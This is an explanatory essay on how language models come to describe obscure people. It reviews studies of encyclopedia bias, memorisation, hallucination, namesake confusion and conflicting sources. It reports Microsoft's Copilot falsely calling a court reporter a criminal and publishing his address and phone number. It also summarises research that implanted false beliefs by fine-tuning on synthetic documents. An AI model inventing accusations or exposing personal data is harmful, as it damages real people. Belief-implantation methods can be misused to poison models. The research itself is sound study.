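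Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 people who had served in national governments between 2016 and 2023. They used expert ratings of each politician's party on nine dimensions, including economic policy, LGBT equality and commitment to democratic pluralism. These scores would be wrong for a politician who disagreed with the party, but no language model helped assign them.

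Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 then each rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), with 0 as neutral. They varied greatly in strictness, with Claude rating 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, but they rarely disagreed on the direction of a bias.

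The judges may have political leanings of their own, so the researchers subtracted each judge's rating of the Grokipedia article from its rating of the Wikipedia article on the same person. To see what this achieves, suppose that

rating = slant of the article + judge's general leniency + judge's reaction to the politician's ideology.

The last two terms are the same for both articles, so the subtraction leaves the difference in slant. This works only if the judge reacts to the politician's ideology equally in both articles. The researchers also analysed each encyclopedia separately, adjusting for each judge's average rating. This corrects for a judge's general leniency but not for a reaction to ideology, so those results depend more on the judges' politics.

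Averaged over the judges, 70.3% of ratings for Wikipedia were neutral, compared with 61.0% for Grokipedia. Every judge rated Grokipedia as further from neutral, even Grok, although its averages were close, at 0.42 for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia. In both encyclopedias, articles that weren't neutral more often favoured the politician than disparaged them.

The table shows some of the separate results. Each number is the change in rating associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the named position. One standard deviation is a typical difference between parties.

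| Party's position | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing on economics | No clear association | +0.221 |
| Support for LGBT equality | +0.077 | −0.095 |
| Support for political pluralism | No clear association | +0.119 |
| Support for women's equality at work | No clear association | −0.050 |

In the direct comparison between encyclopedias, Grokipedia was also relatively more favourable to economically right-wing politicians (by 0.226) and Wikipedia to supporters of LGBT equality (by 0.172). These effects are modest on a scale where adjacent ratings are one point apart. Ideology and the choice of judge together accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in ratings for Wikipedia, compared with 22% for Grokipedia.

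Wikipedia could lack a clear economic slant and still produce Rozado's findings. Most of his names were American, and American party labels combine economic and social views. If Wikipedia's text is somewhat warmer towards social liberals, comparing Democrats with Republicans would show a left-wing slant even if the text had no economic slant. Vlahos and colleagues also rated whole biographies, while Rozado rated mentions of names throughout Wikipedia.

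The researchers based the definition of neutrality in their instructions to the judges on Wikipedia's policy, which might have biased the ratings toward Wikipedia. When they removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. They did not compare the judges with human readers. A model's standard of neutrality may also come partly from Wikipedia, and changing the instructions cannot test for this.

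### Short articles and few editors

In May 2005 an unregistered editor created a hoax biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler that falsely described him as a suspect in the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Robert Kennedy. It stayed on Wikipedia until September. Wikipedia has since tightened its rules, but people still have to apply them, and an article about an obscure person may have few readers who would notice a problem.

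Some evidence suggests that revision makes articles more neutral. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compared political articles in Wikipedia and Britannica by counting phrases particularly favoured by Democrats in Congress, such as "civil rights", or by Republicans, such as "border security". Overall, Wikipedia's articles were more Democratic and more biased than Britannica's, but the difference in bias was smaller for articles with more revisions. The difference disappeared among the most heavily revised quarter of the Wikipedia articles, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia’s not as biased as you might think*.

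Wikipedia's articles were generally longer than Britannica's, and a longer article has more room for partisan phrases. A simple count of those phrases can therefore make a short article look fairer than it is. Per word, the two encyclopedias were almost equally biased.

Revision may also matter less than this comparison implies. In other work, Greenstein and Zhu found that the average slant of 70,000 Wikipedia articles about American politics moved towards neutral over time. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* explains that editing contributed only slightly. Most of the change came from newer articles with less slant, or the opposite slant, which brought the average closer to neutral. The average can therefore improve without helping a person whose slanted article nobody revises.

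Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, estimated Wikipedia editors' political leanings from how much they had contributed to articles on American conservatism and liberalism. The more editors an article had, the closer their average leaning was to the centre. Articles whose editors had more varied leanings also scored higher on an automatic measure of quality, though a high-quality article is not necessarily neutral.

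Some of that movement towards the centre would occur even if editors never corrected one another. If editors arrive independently, the variation in their average leaning shrinks with the square root of their number. The average of four editors varies half as much as a single editor's leaning, and the average of 100 varies a tenth as much. Articles with few editors should therefore be more slanted, some to the left and some to the right. These slants could cancel out across thousands of articles, so Wikipedia could look neutral on average even if many of its short biographies are slanted.

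Even a long list of editors can be misleading, because a small share of them often makes a large share of the revisions, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Competitive Editing in Wikipedia* (2021). People with less than a month on Wikipedia made 34% of edits in general but only 15% of those intended to remove biased wording, according to *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019). *Mind Your POV* (2018) found that experienced editors also use less biased language. An article that attracts only newcomers would probably benefit less from further editing.

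Short, lightly edited biographies are therefore likely to be more slanted, but the main studies of biographies and political names provide little direct evidence of this. Field and colleagues excluded stubs. Vlahos and colleagues first lost most of the politicians on their original list, who lacked an article in one or both encyclopedias, and then dropped articles under 300 words. Rozado's charts of individual names included only those with at least 20 mentions. A better test would match people with short and long biographies by occupation, nationality and age, then compare how far the articles' ratings fall from neutral in either direction.

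## What a model remembers about rarely mentioned people

A slanted article can affect a model's answers from memory only if the model retains something from training on it. For someone covered in four articles, it probably retains very little. In experiments, models first learn what people in general are like, and they learn facts about a particular person only after that person's name has come up many times. If a user asks about someone the model has not learned about, it may still produce a fluent biography from other material.

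### How repeated mentions become a memory

Outsiders can't count how often a given name appeared in a commercial model's training data, so some researchers train small models on biographies of invented people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) created populations in which each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. To write a biography, their software chose a sentence template for each attribute, filled in the person's details and shuffled the sentences. The same person could appear in many biographies, each worded differently.

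For each person, the researchers kept some templates out of training and used them to test whether the model had linked the person to the fact. A model that had only stored the sentence "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai" might fail when a new sentence required Zhu's birthplace.

The models learned in three phases. First, they quickly learned how common each attribute was. If 10% of the population lived in Cairo, a model at this stage would give everyone about a 10% probability of living there. The models then reached a long plateau, during which their predictions about individuals hardly improved. They began to learn who lived where only after the plateau.

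One explanation for the plateau is statistical. A single biography of Zhu isn't enough for the model to learn that Zhu's birthplace stays the same from one biography to the next. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the size of the population, which fits this explanation. If the population doubles, each person appears half as often, so the model has to train twice as long to see each person the same number of times.

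The other explanation is that the model has not yet learned how to recall facts. To predict Zhu's birthplace, it must combine the parts of the name, use the result to look up what its weights store about Zhu, and select the birthplace from that. Until the model uses the name when predicting the birthplace, training responds to a wrong prediction by adjusting how the model handles irrelevant words. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by recording which earlier words a partly trained model used at each point in the text, then training a new model that had to use the same pattern. When the pattern came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

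In real text, a few people get most of the mentions. The researchers imitated this by making the person ranked k-th appear with a frequency proportional to

1 / k^α.

At α = 0 everyone appears equally often, and at α = 1 the thousandth person appears a thousandth as often as the first. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. Frequent coverage of a few people apparently helps a model develop a recall mechanism that then works for everyone. But after the plateau, the model was slowest to learn about the people mentioned least. Coverage of celebrities may therefore prepare a model to learn about Dora Pell, the water commissioner, but the model still needs text about her.

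Copied news stories provide repetition without variety. As Zucchet and colleagues note, earlier work on invented biographies found that a model needs enough variation in wording to acquire knowledge it can use flexibly. Eight identical reports of Edwin Marl's arrest might teach a model to complete a sentence from the report but not to answer a question about who Marl is. Many developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which greatly reduces memorisation, according to Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). The eight copies might then have little more effect than one. Rewritten versions are more likely to survive this filtering, and they add variety. A model is therefore probably most likely to remember a dominant source that other outlets paraphrase.

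Models are generally less likely to retain facts that appear rarely in their training text. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that a fact's expected influence on the weights is proportional to its frequency in that text, and that later training on more common material often overwrites a rare fact's small contribution. However, Staufer cites research in which models were more likely to memorise rare sequences word for word, especially sequences with little context. A model could therefore reproduce an odd sentence about an obscure person without having learned anything else about them.

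The models in the biography experiments had only about 44 million weights, and every sentence in their training data stated one clear fact. Newspaper articles are messier, and commercial models are thousands of times larger, so the experiments cannot establish how many articles about a real person a commercial model needs to remember facts about them.

### The divide in real models

Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that language models are less accurate about rare subjects. Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate a subject's popularity, and found that increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a generated biography into short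 claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. Scores were lower for rarer subjects.

The same divide appears in newer models. Staufer tested 15 open models on 200 people from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Half had a high web presence and half a low one, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. The questions covered occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. For each question, the model had to rank a correct answer above 100 alternatives.

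Because a name alone can give away some of these answers, such as "Italian" for Giulia Bianchi, Staufer gave each candidate answer a score of

(boost from the real name) − (average boost from similar-looking names),

where the boost is how much more probable the answer becomes when the name replaces a phrase such as "this person". If Bianchi's name boosts "Italian" by 2.0 and scrambled versions of it do so by 1.9, the answer gets only 0.1. What remains is closer to knowledge of the individual.

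The table shows the average share of facts that three models recalled. A fact counted as recalled only if the model answered all 11 wordings of the question correctly.

| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no fact recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

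Increasing the model's size did not by itself close the gap between well-known and lesser-known people. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 recalled 18.7% of the facts about lesser-known people, less than the 8-billion-parameter version. The strict rule excludes facts that the model recalls only under some wordings. When one successful wording was enough to count a fact as recalled, LLaMA 3.1-8B recalled more than 80% of the facts about well-known people.

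Even the lesser-known group had entries in Wikidata, which most local officials and private citizens lack. The test is also easier than writing a biography, because the correct answer is always among the options. 22.4% is probably too high for someone like Pell.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines where wrong answers come from. The researchers gave two models 12,293 unfinished statements based on Wikidata, such as one about the city where a person was born, and compared the completions with the correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 of the statements correctly.

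The researchers classified the others by blocking the model from drawing on the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer depended on something the model associated with the subject, and they called these errors associated hallucinations. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is one example, because Obama's name often appears near the word "Chicago". They called an error an unassociated hallucination if the change was small, since the model would have given much the same answer for somebody else. They sorted the results by the subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views.

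| LLaMA-3-8B's answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, associated with the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, unassociated | 94% | 34% |

For the most popular subjects, about 29% of the model's errors (14 out of 48) depended on something it associated with the subject, compared with about 1% (1 out of 95) for the least popular. The model usually got obscure subjects wrong because it had learned almost nothing about them, and rarely because it had learned something misleading.

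The 94% may include some errors that drew weakly on the name. The dividing line was the average change among correct answers, so an error counts as unassociated if it depended on the name less than an average correct answer did. In separate tests, however, unassociated errors also relied much less on the model's internal representation of the subject. The study doesn't report people separately from other subjects in the popularity groups. LLaMA-3-8B is also a small model from 2024, and larger models may retain more about people and facts that rarely appear in training text.

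### Facts that appear only once

A model can invent facts about rarely mentioned people even if its training text contains no mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on these errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

Suppose some training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Four celebrities account for 20 statements each, and 20 other people for one each. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, is 20/100, or 20%. The next statement from the same kind of text also has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, because when many people have appeared only once, many more have probably not appeared yet.

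After pretraining, a model tends to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities roughly match how often things occur. It will therefore produce birthdays for new people about 20% of the time. It has no information about them and will guess the right day once in 365 attempts, so its expected error rate is

20% × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%.

The errors in this example all concern people missing from the text. The number of people who appear once indicates how many others are missing.

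The theorem makes the argument exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, N the number of statements, E the number of possible wrong answers and δ a measure of miscalibration. The limit is useless for 100 statements, because the third term alone exceeds 6. For 100 million statements with the same singleton rate, perfect calibration and 364 wrong dates, it is

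0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180.

At least 18% of the model's birthdays would be wrong.

In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved the hallucination rate in some cases but made the model less calibrated.

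The limit applies even to an ideal learner. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), adds that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucination about facts that appear more than once. But real models in the biography experiments had to encounter facts about individuals many times to learn them, so a second article about Pell would not guarantee that a model remembers her.

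The theorem is also of little use for predicting a model's evaluative stance toward an obscure person, though it does apply to details such as birthdays. There are 364 wrong birthdays for each person, but only two wrong stances if a stance must be favourable, neutral or unfavourable. E is then 2, so 2/E is 1, and the lower limit falls below zero. A model could get the general tone of a person's coverage right by luck, or by applying a rule about the person's occupation, even where it invents every date.

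### Admitting ignorance

When a model doesn't know who a person is, the best answer is to say so. That answer takes no stance, and no source can slant it. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since post-training can teach a model to abstain. But when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three chatbots also each gave a different title and year for his dissertation, all wrong. Kalai is a well-published computer scientist, so text containing his name is not scarce.

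Models guess partly because of how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

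They also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers did not agree. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, which would lower their position on an ordinary leaderboard.

Teaching a model to abstain should be easier for questions about obscure people than for questions about famous ones. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of them. It refused only 33% of those that had led to associated errors, because its internal activity during these errors closely resembled its activity during correct recall. A model can therefore often learn to detect that it lacks information about Dora Pell, but it has more trouble detecting that something it associates with a well-known politician is false.

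Badhe and colleagues describe models that learn from caution training to hedge on or decline obscure but harmless questions, even when their weights hold some of the answer. A reply with no information about a person is therefore weak evidence that the model retained nothing about them.

### Guessing from a name or occupation

A model that does not abstain can fall back on its prior. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Brenda Johnston, an unknown person whose birthplace a model might give as Portland. Portland is plausible for an English-speaking person, and it would suit many other names equally well. Badhe and colleagues describe the same process for groups. A model given only the information that someone was born in eighteenth-century France may describe that person as a peasant. Training rewards such answers because, for a rarely mentioned person, a common continuation is usually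 a safer prediction than the true one.

The invented biographies show how a guess can become overconfident. During the plateau, a model's predictions about an unknown person matched the population, so it would assign Cairo a 10% probability if 10% of people lived there. Once it started to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people absent from its training text. Its confidence was still lower for them than for people in the text, but a reader sees only the sentence "She lives in Cairo", which looks the same whether the model learned it or guessed.

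*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), a study of how models process first names, stresses that a name does not determine a person's ethnicity, abilities or character. It also describes names as lexical objects specific to each model, since one model may treat a name as a single piece of text while another breaks it into several. Badhe and colleagues report that rare names tend to be split into more fragments, which makes it harder for a model to build a coherent representation of the person.

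A prior can include a judgement. If most training text about water commissioners concerns contaminated supplies, a model that has learned nothing about Pell might describe her as controversial. Her relatives might blame the local paper, but replacing every article in it with a flattering one would not change that answer.

### Borrowing from a namesake

An obscure person may share a name with someone the model does know. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) test how models handle shared names. Their test, AmbigBio, uses 500 names that each belonged to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. For each name, software fetched the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, and a model wrote a biography from them.

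Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of an American football figure. Another biography, of the John Hemming who explored the Amazon, included a school and a physics degree from the lives of two other men of that name. FActScore gave both texts 100% because it checks each claim separately, and every claim was true of some Hanley or Hemming. A revised score requires all claims that appear to describe one person to be true of the same person. It gave the Hemming biography 71%.

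When human annotators applied the revised score to two open models, Llama and Tulu, it was 8% to 16% below the original score. ChatGPT distinguished namesakes better than the four open models in the study, though all five models are now old.

The models were given the passages, so their mistakes came from combining documents, not from faulty memory. Everyone in the test also had a Wikipedia page. If only one of two namesakes is famous, a model answering from memory may have information about only the famous one. Wang and Song found that GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave ordinary people the occupations of famous namesakes, which suggests that newer models can still confuse namesakes.

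When a model confuses a person with a namesake, it can pick up the attitude of the namesake's coverage as well as the facts. If another Dora Pell, in a different country, went to prison for fraud, a model might describe Dora Pell the water commissioner unfavourably because of articles about the other woman. Anyone looking for the cause in the commissioner's own coverage would not find it.

### The court reporter

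Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who spent decades reporting on trials in and around Tübingen. In 2024 he entered his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers, all descriptions of defendants in cases he had covered.

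heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, which draws on Bernklau's account to the broadcaster SWR, gives more of the answer. Copilot stated that a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau had confessed in court and was ashamed and remorseful. It expressed regret that someone with such a criminal past had a family, and supplied his full address and telephone number. The false claims disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but Copilot was repeating them a few days later.

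Simon Thorne, the computer scientist who wrote the Nieman Lab article, attributes Copilot's answer to its training. Bernklau's name appeared above many reports of abuse, violence and fraud, so those became the words most likely to follow it. This is plausible, but Thorne inferred it from how language models generally work and did not test it. Web search may also have contributed. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot cited several web sources. One was a video of Bernklau's own, but most had no connection to him, including a video about the Nuremberg trials. Copilot might have misread his articles after fetching them, or combined search results with associations learned in training.

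The model apparently produced a damning portrait of Bernklau from fair and accurate text because it confused him with the people he wrote about. This differs from a case in which a hostile newspaper has covered someone unfairly, since Bernklau's articles didn't criticise him and there is no sign that anyone else had accused him of a crime. As heise online notes, the same could happen to judges, lawyers and others whose work puts their names next to other people's crimes.

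The case also shows that counting mentions can overstate how well sources cover a person. Bernklau's name may appear on hundreds of pages, but very few of them may describe him, so as a subject he could be as obscure as Edwin Marl. A model may have enough text to connect such a name with a topic but too little to learn the person's role in it.

### When a source's slant can survive

For a source's slant to affect an answer from memory, the model must have retained something from that source. Let r be the probability that it did. If it retained the account, the answer has some stance S(account). If not, and it doesn't abstain, the answer has the stance S(prior). The average stance is then

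r × S(account) + (1 − r) × S(prior).

Now compare a favourable archive with an unfavourable one, as in the first section. The prior is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the effect of slant becomes

D = r × [S(favourable account) − S(unfavourable account)].

Suppose the two accounts would produce stances of +0.3 and −0.4 if the model retained them. D is 0.35 when r = 0.5 but only 0.035 when r = 0.05, which a test could easily miss. If the model retains nothing, any hostility in its answer must have come from a stereotype, a namesake or a confusion of roles.

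The calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to retain praise and blame. But other outlets are more likely to rewrite a scandal than a tribute, and this more varied repetition may give the unfavourable archive a higher r. The calculation also treats the archive as a single account, whereas a model that retains several accounts may have to resolve conflicts between them.

Tests of factual recall may underestimate how much of a slant a model retains. A model can fail to name someone's birthplace and still faintly associate the name with trouble, which might be enough to change an adjective in its answer. The low rate of associated errors among LLaMA-3-8B's least popular subjects is evidence against this, but those errors concerned facts such as cities, and the researchers did not score tone. Staufer also asked only factual questions. To test whether a model can retain tone without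 facts, a researcher would have to train models on favourable and unfavourable accounts of the same obscure people, then compare the stance of their answers, including cases where the models could not recall any facts.

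## Which account survives when sources disagree

A model's training text may contain eight reports of Edwin Marl's arrest and one of his acquittal. Nobody reconciles them, and training on each one shifts the model's weights slightly towards that version of events. A model that learned only to match the text would continue his name with the arrest eight times out of nine and with the acquittal once. A chatbot that always chose the most probable continuation would mention only the arrest, even if five documents reported the arrest and four the acquittal.

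Models do more than count documents, however. The style of a text and its agreement with other texts can also affect which version prevails.

### Newspaper style and agreement with the majority

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two incompatible biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. In one test, five newspaper-style texts supported one biography and five social-media-style texts supported the other. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model Meta had already trained, by training it further on this small collection of texts.

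To see which version had prevailed, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to pairs of short, plain sentences, such as one for each birthplace. The preference score for style A over style B is

Pr(A, B) = (pairs in which A's version is more probable) / (all pairs),

so 50% means that neither style has an advantage.

| Comparison | Average score | Birth date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
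| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The averages depend heavily on birth dates. For employers, the models preferred newspaper style only slightly over social media. The preference also varied between models, from 57.2% for a Chinese model to 77.3% for Pythia-6.9B, and within the Pythia family it grew with model size.

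Li and colleagues suspected that models favour newspaper style because newspapers usually agree with the rest of the training text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and began each biography with the name of a newspaper from one group. For some people, they added ten texts with no named source, nine of which matched the first group's version. Other people had only two conflicting texts, one from each group. For these people, the model favoured the first group's version, because that group had agreed with most of the added texts about others. When the added texts matched both groups equally often, the model showed almost no preference. The same method reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style.

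The people with one text on each side resemble sparsely covered people, although the model was trained on their texts several times. A model might therefore favour a local newspaper's account of Dora Pell, the water commissioner, because the newspaper agrees with other sources about everyone else. This is usually sensible, but if the newspaper reported football scores and council votes accurately, the model would have learned to favour it even if its owner held a grudge against Pell.

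The name of a respectable source may matter less than the style of the text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. The model adopted claims equally well whether they were attributed to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly.

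These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues used equal numbers of two competing versions, while every document that Slocum and colleagues added supported the same claim. The tax assessor's four documents, all by one author, also contain no competing version, so the author's reputation may make little difference to what a model learns.

Preference scores can mislead when one side of a disagreement appears in several versions. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) explains the arithmetic. Suppose half the training text gives the correct answer to a question and the other half is divided evenly among N wrong answers. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5/N to each wrong one. If N is at least 2, the correct answer scores higher than each wrong answer, even though the model has no preference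 for truth. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of style by giving each side a single version.

The same arithmetic can work against someone whose defenders all make different points. If a critic repeats one accusation in half of the text about Pell, and five neighbours each praise something different in the other half, the accusation has a probability of 0.5 and each compliment has 0.1. The model is therefore more likely to mention the accusation than any one compliment, even though half the text is favourable.

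### One answer where there should be two

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns 402 disagreements between real sources into ElephantBench, a test of 1,094 questions. Each question has two answers supported by reputable sources. For instance, Mother Teresa's date of birth appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910, apparently because some sources use the date of her baptism.

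The researchers looked for disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, because developers are unlikely to repeat facts from such pages extra times in training. A language model sorted the pages by topic and searched for pairs that gave incompatible values for the same detail. Another model turned 4,127 of these conflicts into 8,254 candidate questions. A program with web access then looked for independent support for each answer, and human reviewers checked the questions that remained.

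Pan and colleagues put the questions to 32 models without web access. They asked for every value the model remembered if reputable sources disagreed, so the usual tendency to give one answer can't fully explain why a model gave only one value. The table shows six of the results.

| Model | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
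| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Even Kimi K3, which had the best result of all 32 models, omitted an account on nearly half the questions. The larger of the two Qwen models is about 200 times the size of the smaller one. It failed far less often, but much of the improvement consisted of answers with only one account. A bigger model may therefore contain information about more people but still include only one side.

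Reasoning at length before answering added 14 percentage points to GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers, but slightly lowered the rate for the smallest Qwen models. When Qwen3.5-2B answered directly, it gave both 1817 and 1818 as possible birth years for the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, but with reasoning it gave only 1818 and described that year as generally accepted.

For 206 questions, no model gave both accounts. One of these questions concerned the fashion designers Domenico Dolce and Stefano Gabbana, whom an Italian court found guilty of tax evasion. One report said the court had sentenced each of them to a year and eight months in jail. Another gave the same sentence but added that it was suspended. A reader who saw only the first report would probably expect the designers to go to prison.

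To examine the role of coverage, the researchers counted the documents that supported each answer in a large public collection of web text, leaving out those they had used to write the question. They called the answer with more documents the majority account and the other the minority account. Because a few answers had very large counts, they used log(1 + N), where N is the number of documents, and put both sides on a common scale. They then fitted

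outcome = α + β₁ × majority exposure + β₂ × minority exposure + error

separately for the share of models that gave both accounts, one account or neither. The table shows the change in percentage points when one side's exposure rises by one standard deviation and the other side's stays the same.

| More exposure for | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
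| The minority account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When the majority account had more documents, failures were less common but one-sided answers were more common. Complete answers became more common only when the minority account had more documents. If this applied to Marl, more copies of the arrest story would make a model more likely to give information about him, but no more likely to mention his acquittal.

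The logarithm also implies that the first few documents matter most. A ninth arrest report would raise log(1 + N) by log(10/9), or 0.11, while a second report of the acquittal would raise it by log(3/2), or 0.41. Getting one more outlet to report the verdict could therefore help Marl more than preventing another copy of the arrest story. This calculation relies on the exact form of the researchers' equation, which they did not test on anyone like him.

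The regression is weaker evidence than its precise numbers make it seem. Most developers don't disclose their training text, so Pan and colleagues used the public collection as a stand-in, and its counts may differ from those in any particular model's training text. They measured associations, and other features of a topic might affect both its coverage and the models' answers. The results suggest that the majority account usually survives, but the score doesn't measure this directly, because a one-sided answer receives the same score whichever account it contains.

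ElephantBench also tests facts rather than judgements. A model can give two dates for Mother Teresa's birth without taking any view of her, and the reviewers excluded harmful allegations and sensitive personal details. The test doesn't include sparsely covered people either, since both accounts needed independent support from public sources. The best models knew at least one of the two accounts for about 98% of the questions.

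### The account that loses

An account missing from a model's answer may still have left a trace in the weights. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for such traces in four small models. They trained the models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that differed only in a university or an employer. They also trained a control for each model on the same collection without the second biographies. The models trained on both versions gave the second one for about half of the people with two biographies, as one would expect when each version appears in one document.

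A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at any one of them. The version of GPT-2 XL with contradictory biographies and its twin became more certain at the same pace until layer 40 of 48. After that, the twin kept growing more certain, while the first version grew less certain as some of the probability shifted to competing answers. The other three models also showed signs of conflict mainly in their final layers.

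Pham and colleagues then tried to make the models give the losing answer instead. When they amplified the components that contributed most to that answer, the models switched to it for 84% to 99% of the invented people, depending on the model. In a similar test with real subjects, the answer switched 48% to 78% of the time. They also searched for a single set of components that settles conflicts in general but found no good candidate. They suggest that separate components retrieve the competing facts and that the answer depends on which of them the question activates more strongly.

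If so, the wording of a question could determine which account of Marl a user sees. "Who is Edwin Marl?" might bring up the arrest, while "How did Edwin Marl's trial end?" might bring up the acquittal. The user would need to know about the trial to ask the second question. This evidence comes from models with at most four billion parameters, and the researchers intervened in only one type of component. Larger commercial models, which they did not study, may handle conflicts differently.

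### Denials and retractions

A denial usually repeats the accusation. The sentence "Pell denied embezzling public money" puts her name next to embezzlement, and a model could learn this association without learning that she disputed the charge.

Slocum and colleagues tested an extreme form of the problem by beginning each of their training documents with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the warning also identified the false parts. These warnings made the model less likely to adopt absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The model learned the plausible claims even though it easily identified the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

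An accusation of theft against an unknown caretaker is plausible, and a model would have little other knowledge of him to contradict it. But the comparison is imperfect because Slocum and colleagues attached short warnings to thousands of documents that argued for a claim in detail, whereas a newspaper may give a denial as much space as the accusation. They also fine-tuned a finished model, which may respond differently from a model in pretraining. The model did avoid adopting a false claim when they trained it on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend the claim was true, but news articles contain no such instruction.

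Direct, consistent statements worked best in these experiments, so a denial may be more effective if it states what happened. For example, "A jury acquitted Edwin Marl" gives a model a new fact to learn, while "Edwin Marl is not a thief" gives it little besides his name and the word "thief".

Retractions and official corrections are often separate documents that may never enter the training text. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, compared official corrections of European Union laws with a public dataset for training legal models. Of the 2,082 corrected passages that Gracia could check, 1,989 (95.5%) still had the original error. A dataset of scientific papers contained about 12,200 retracted papers, and for an estimated 79% of these, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction.

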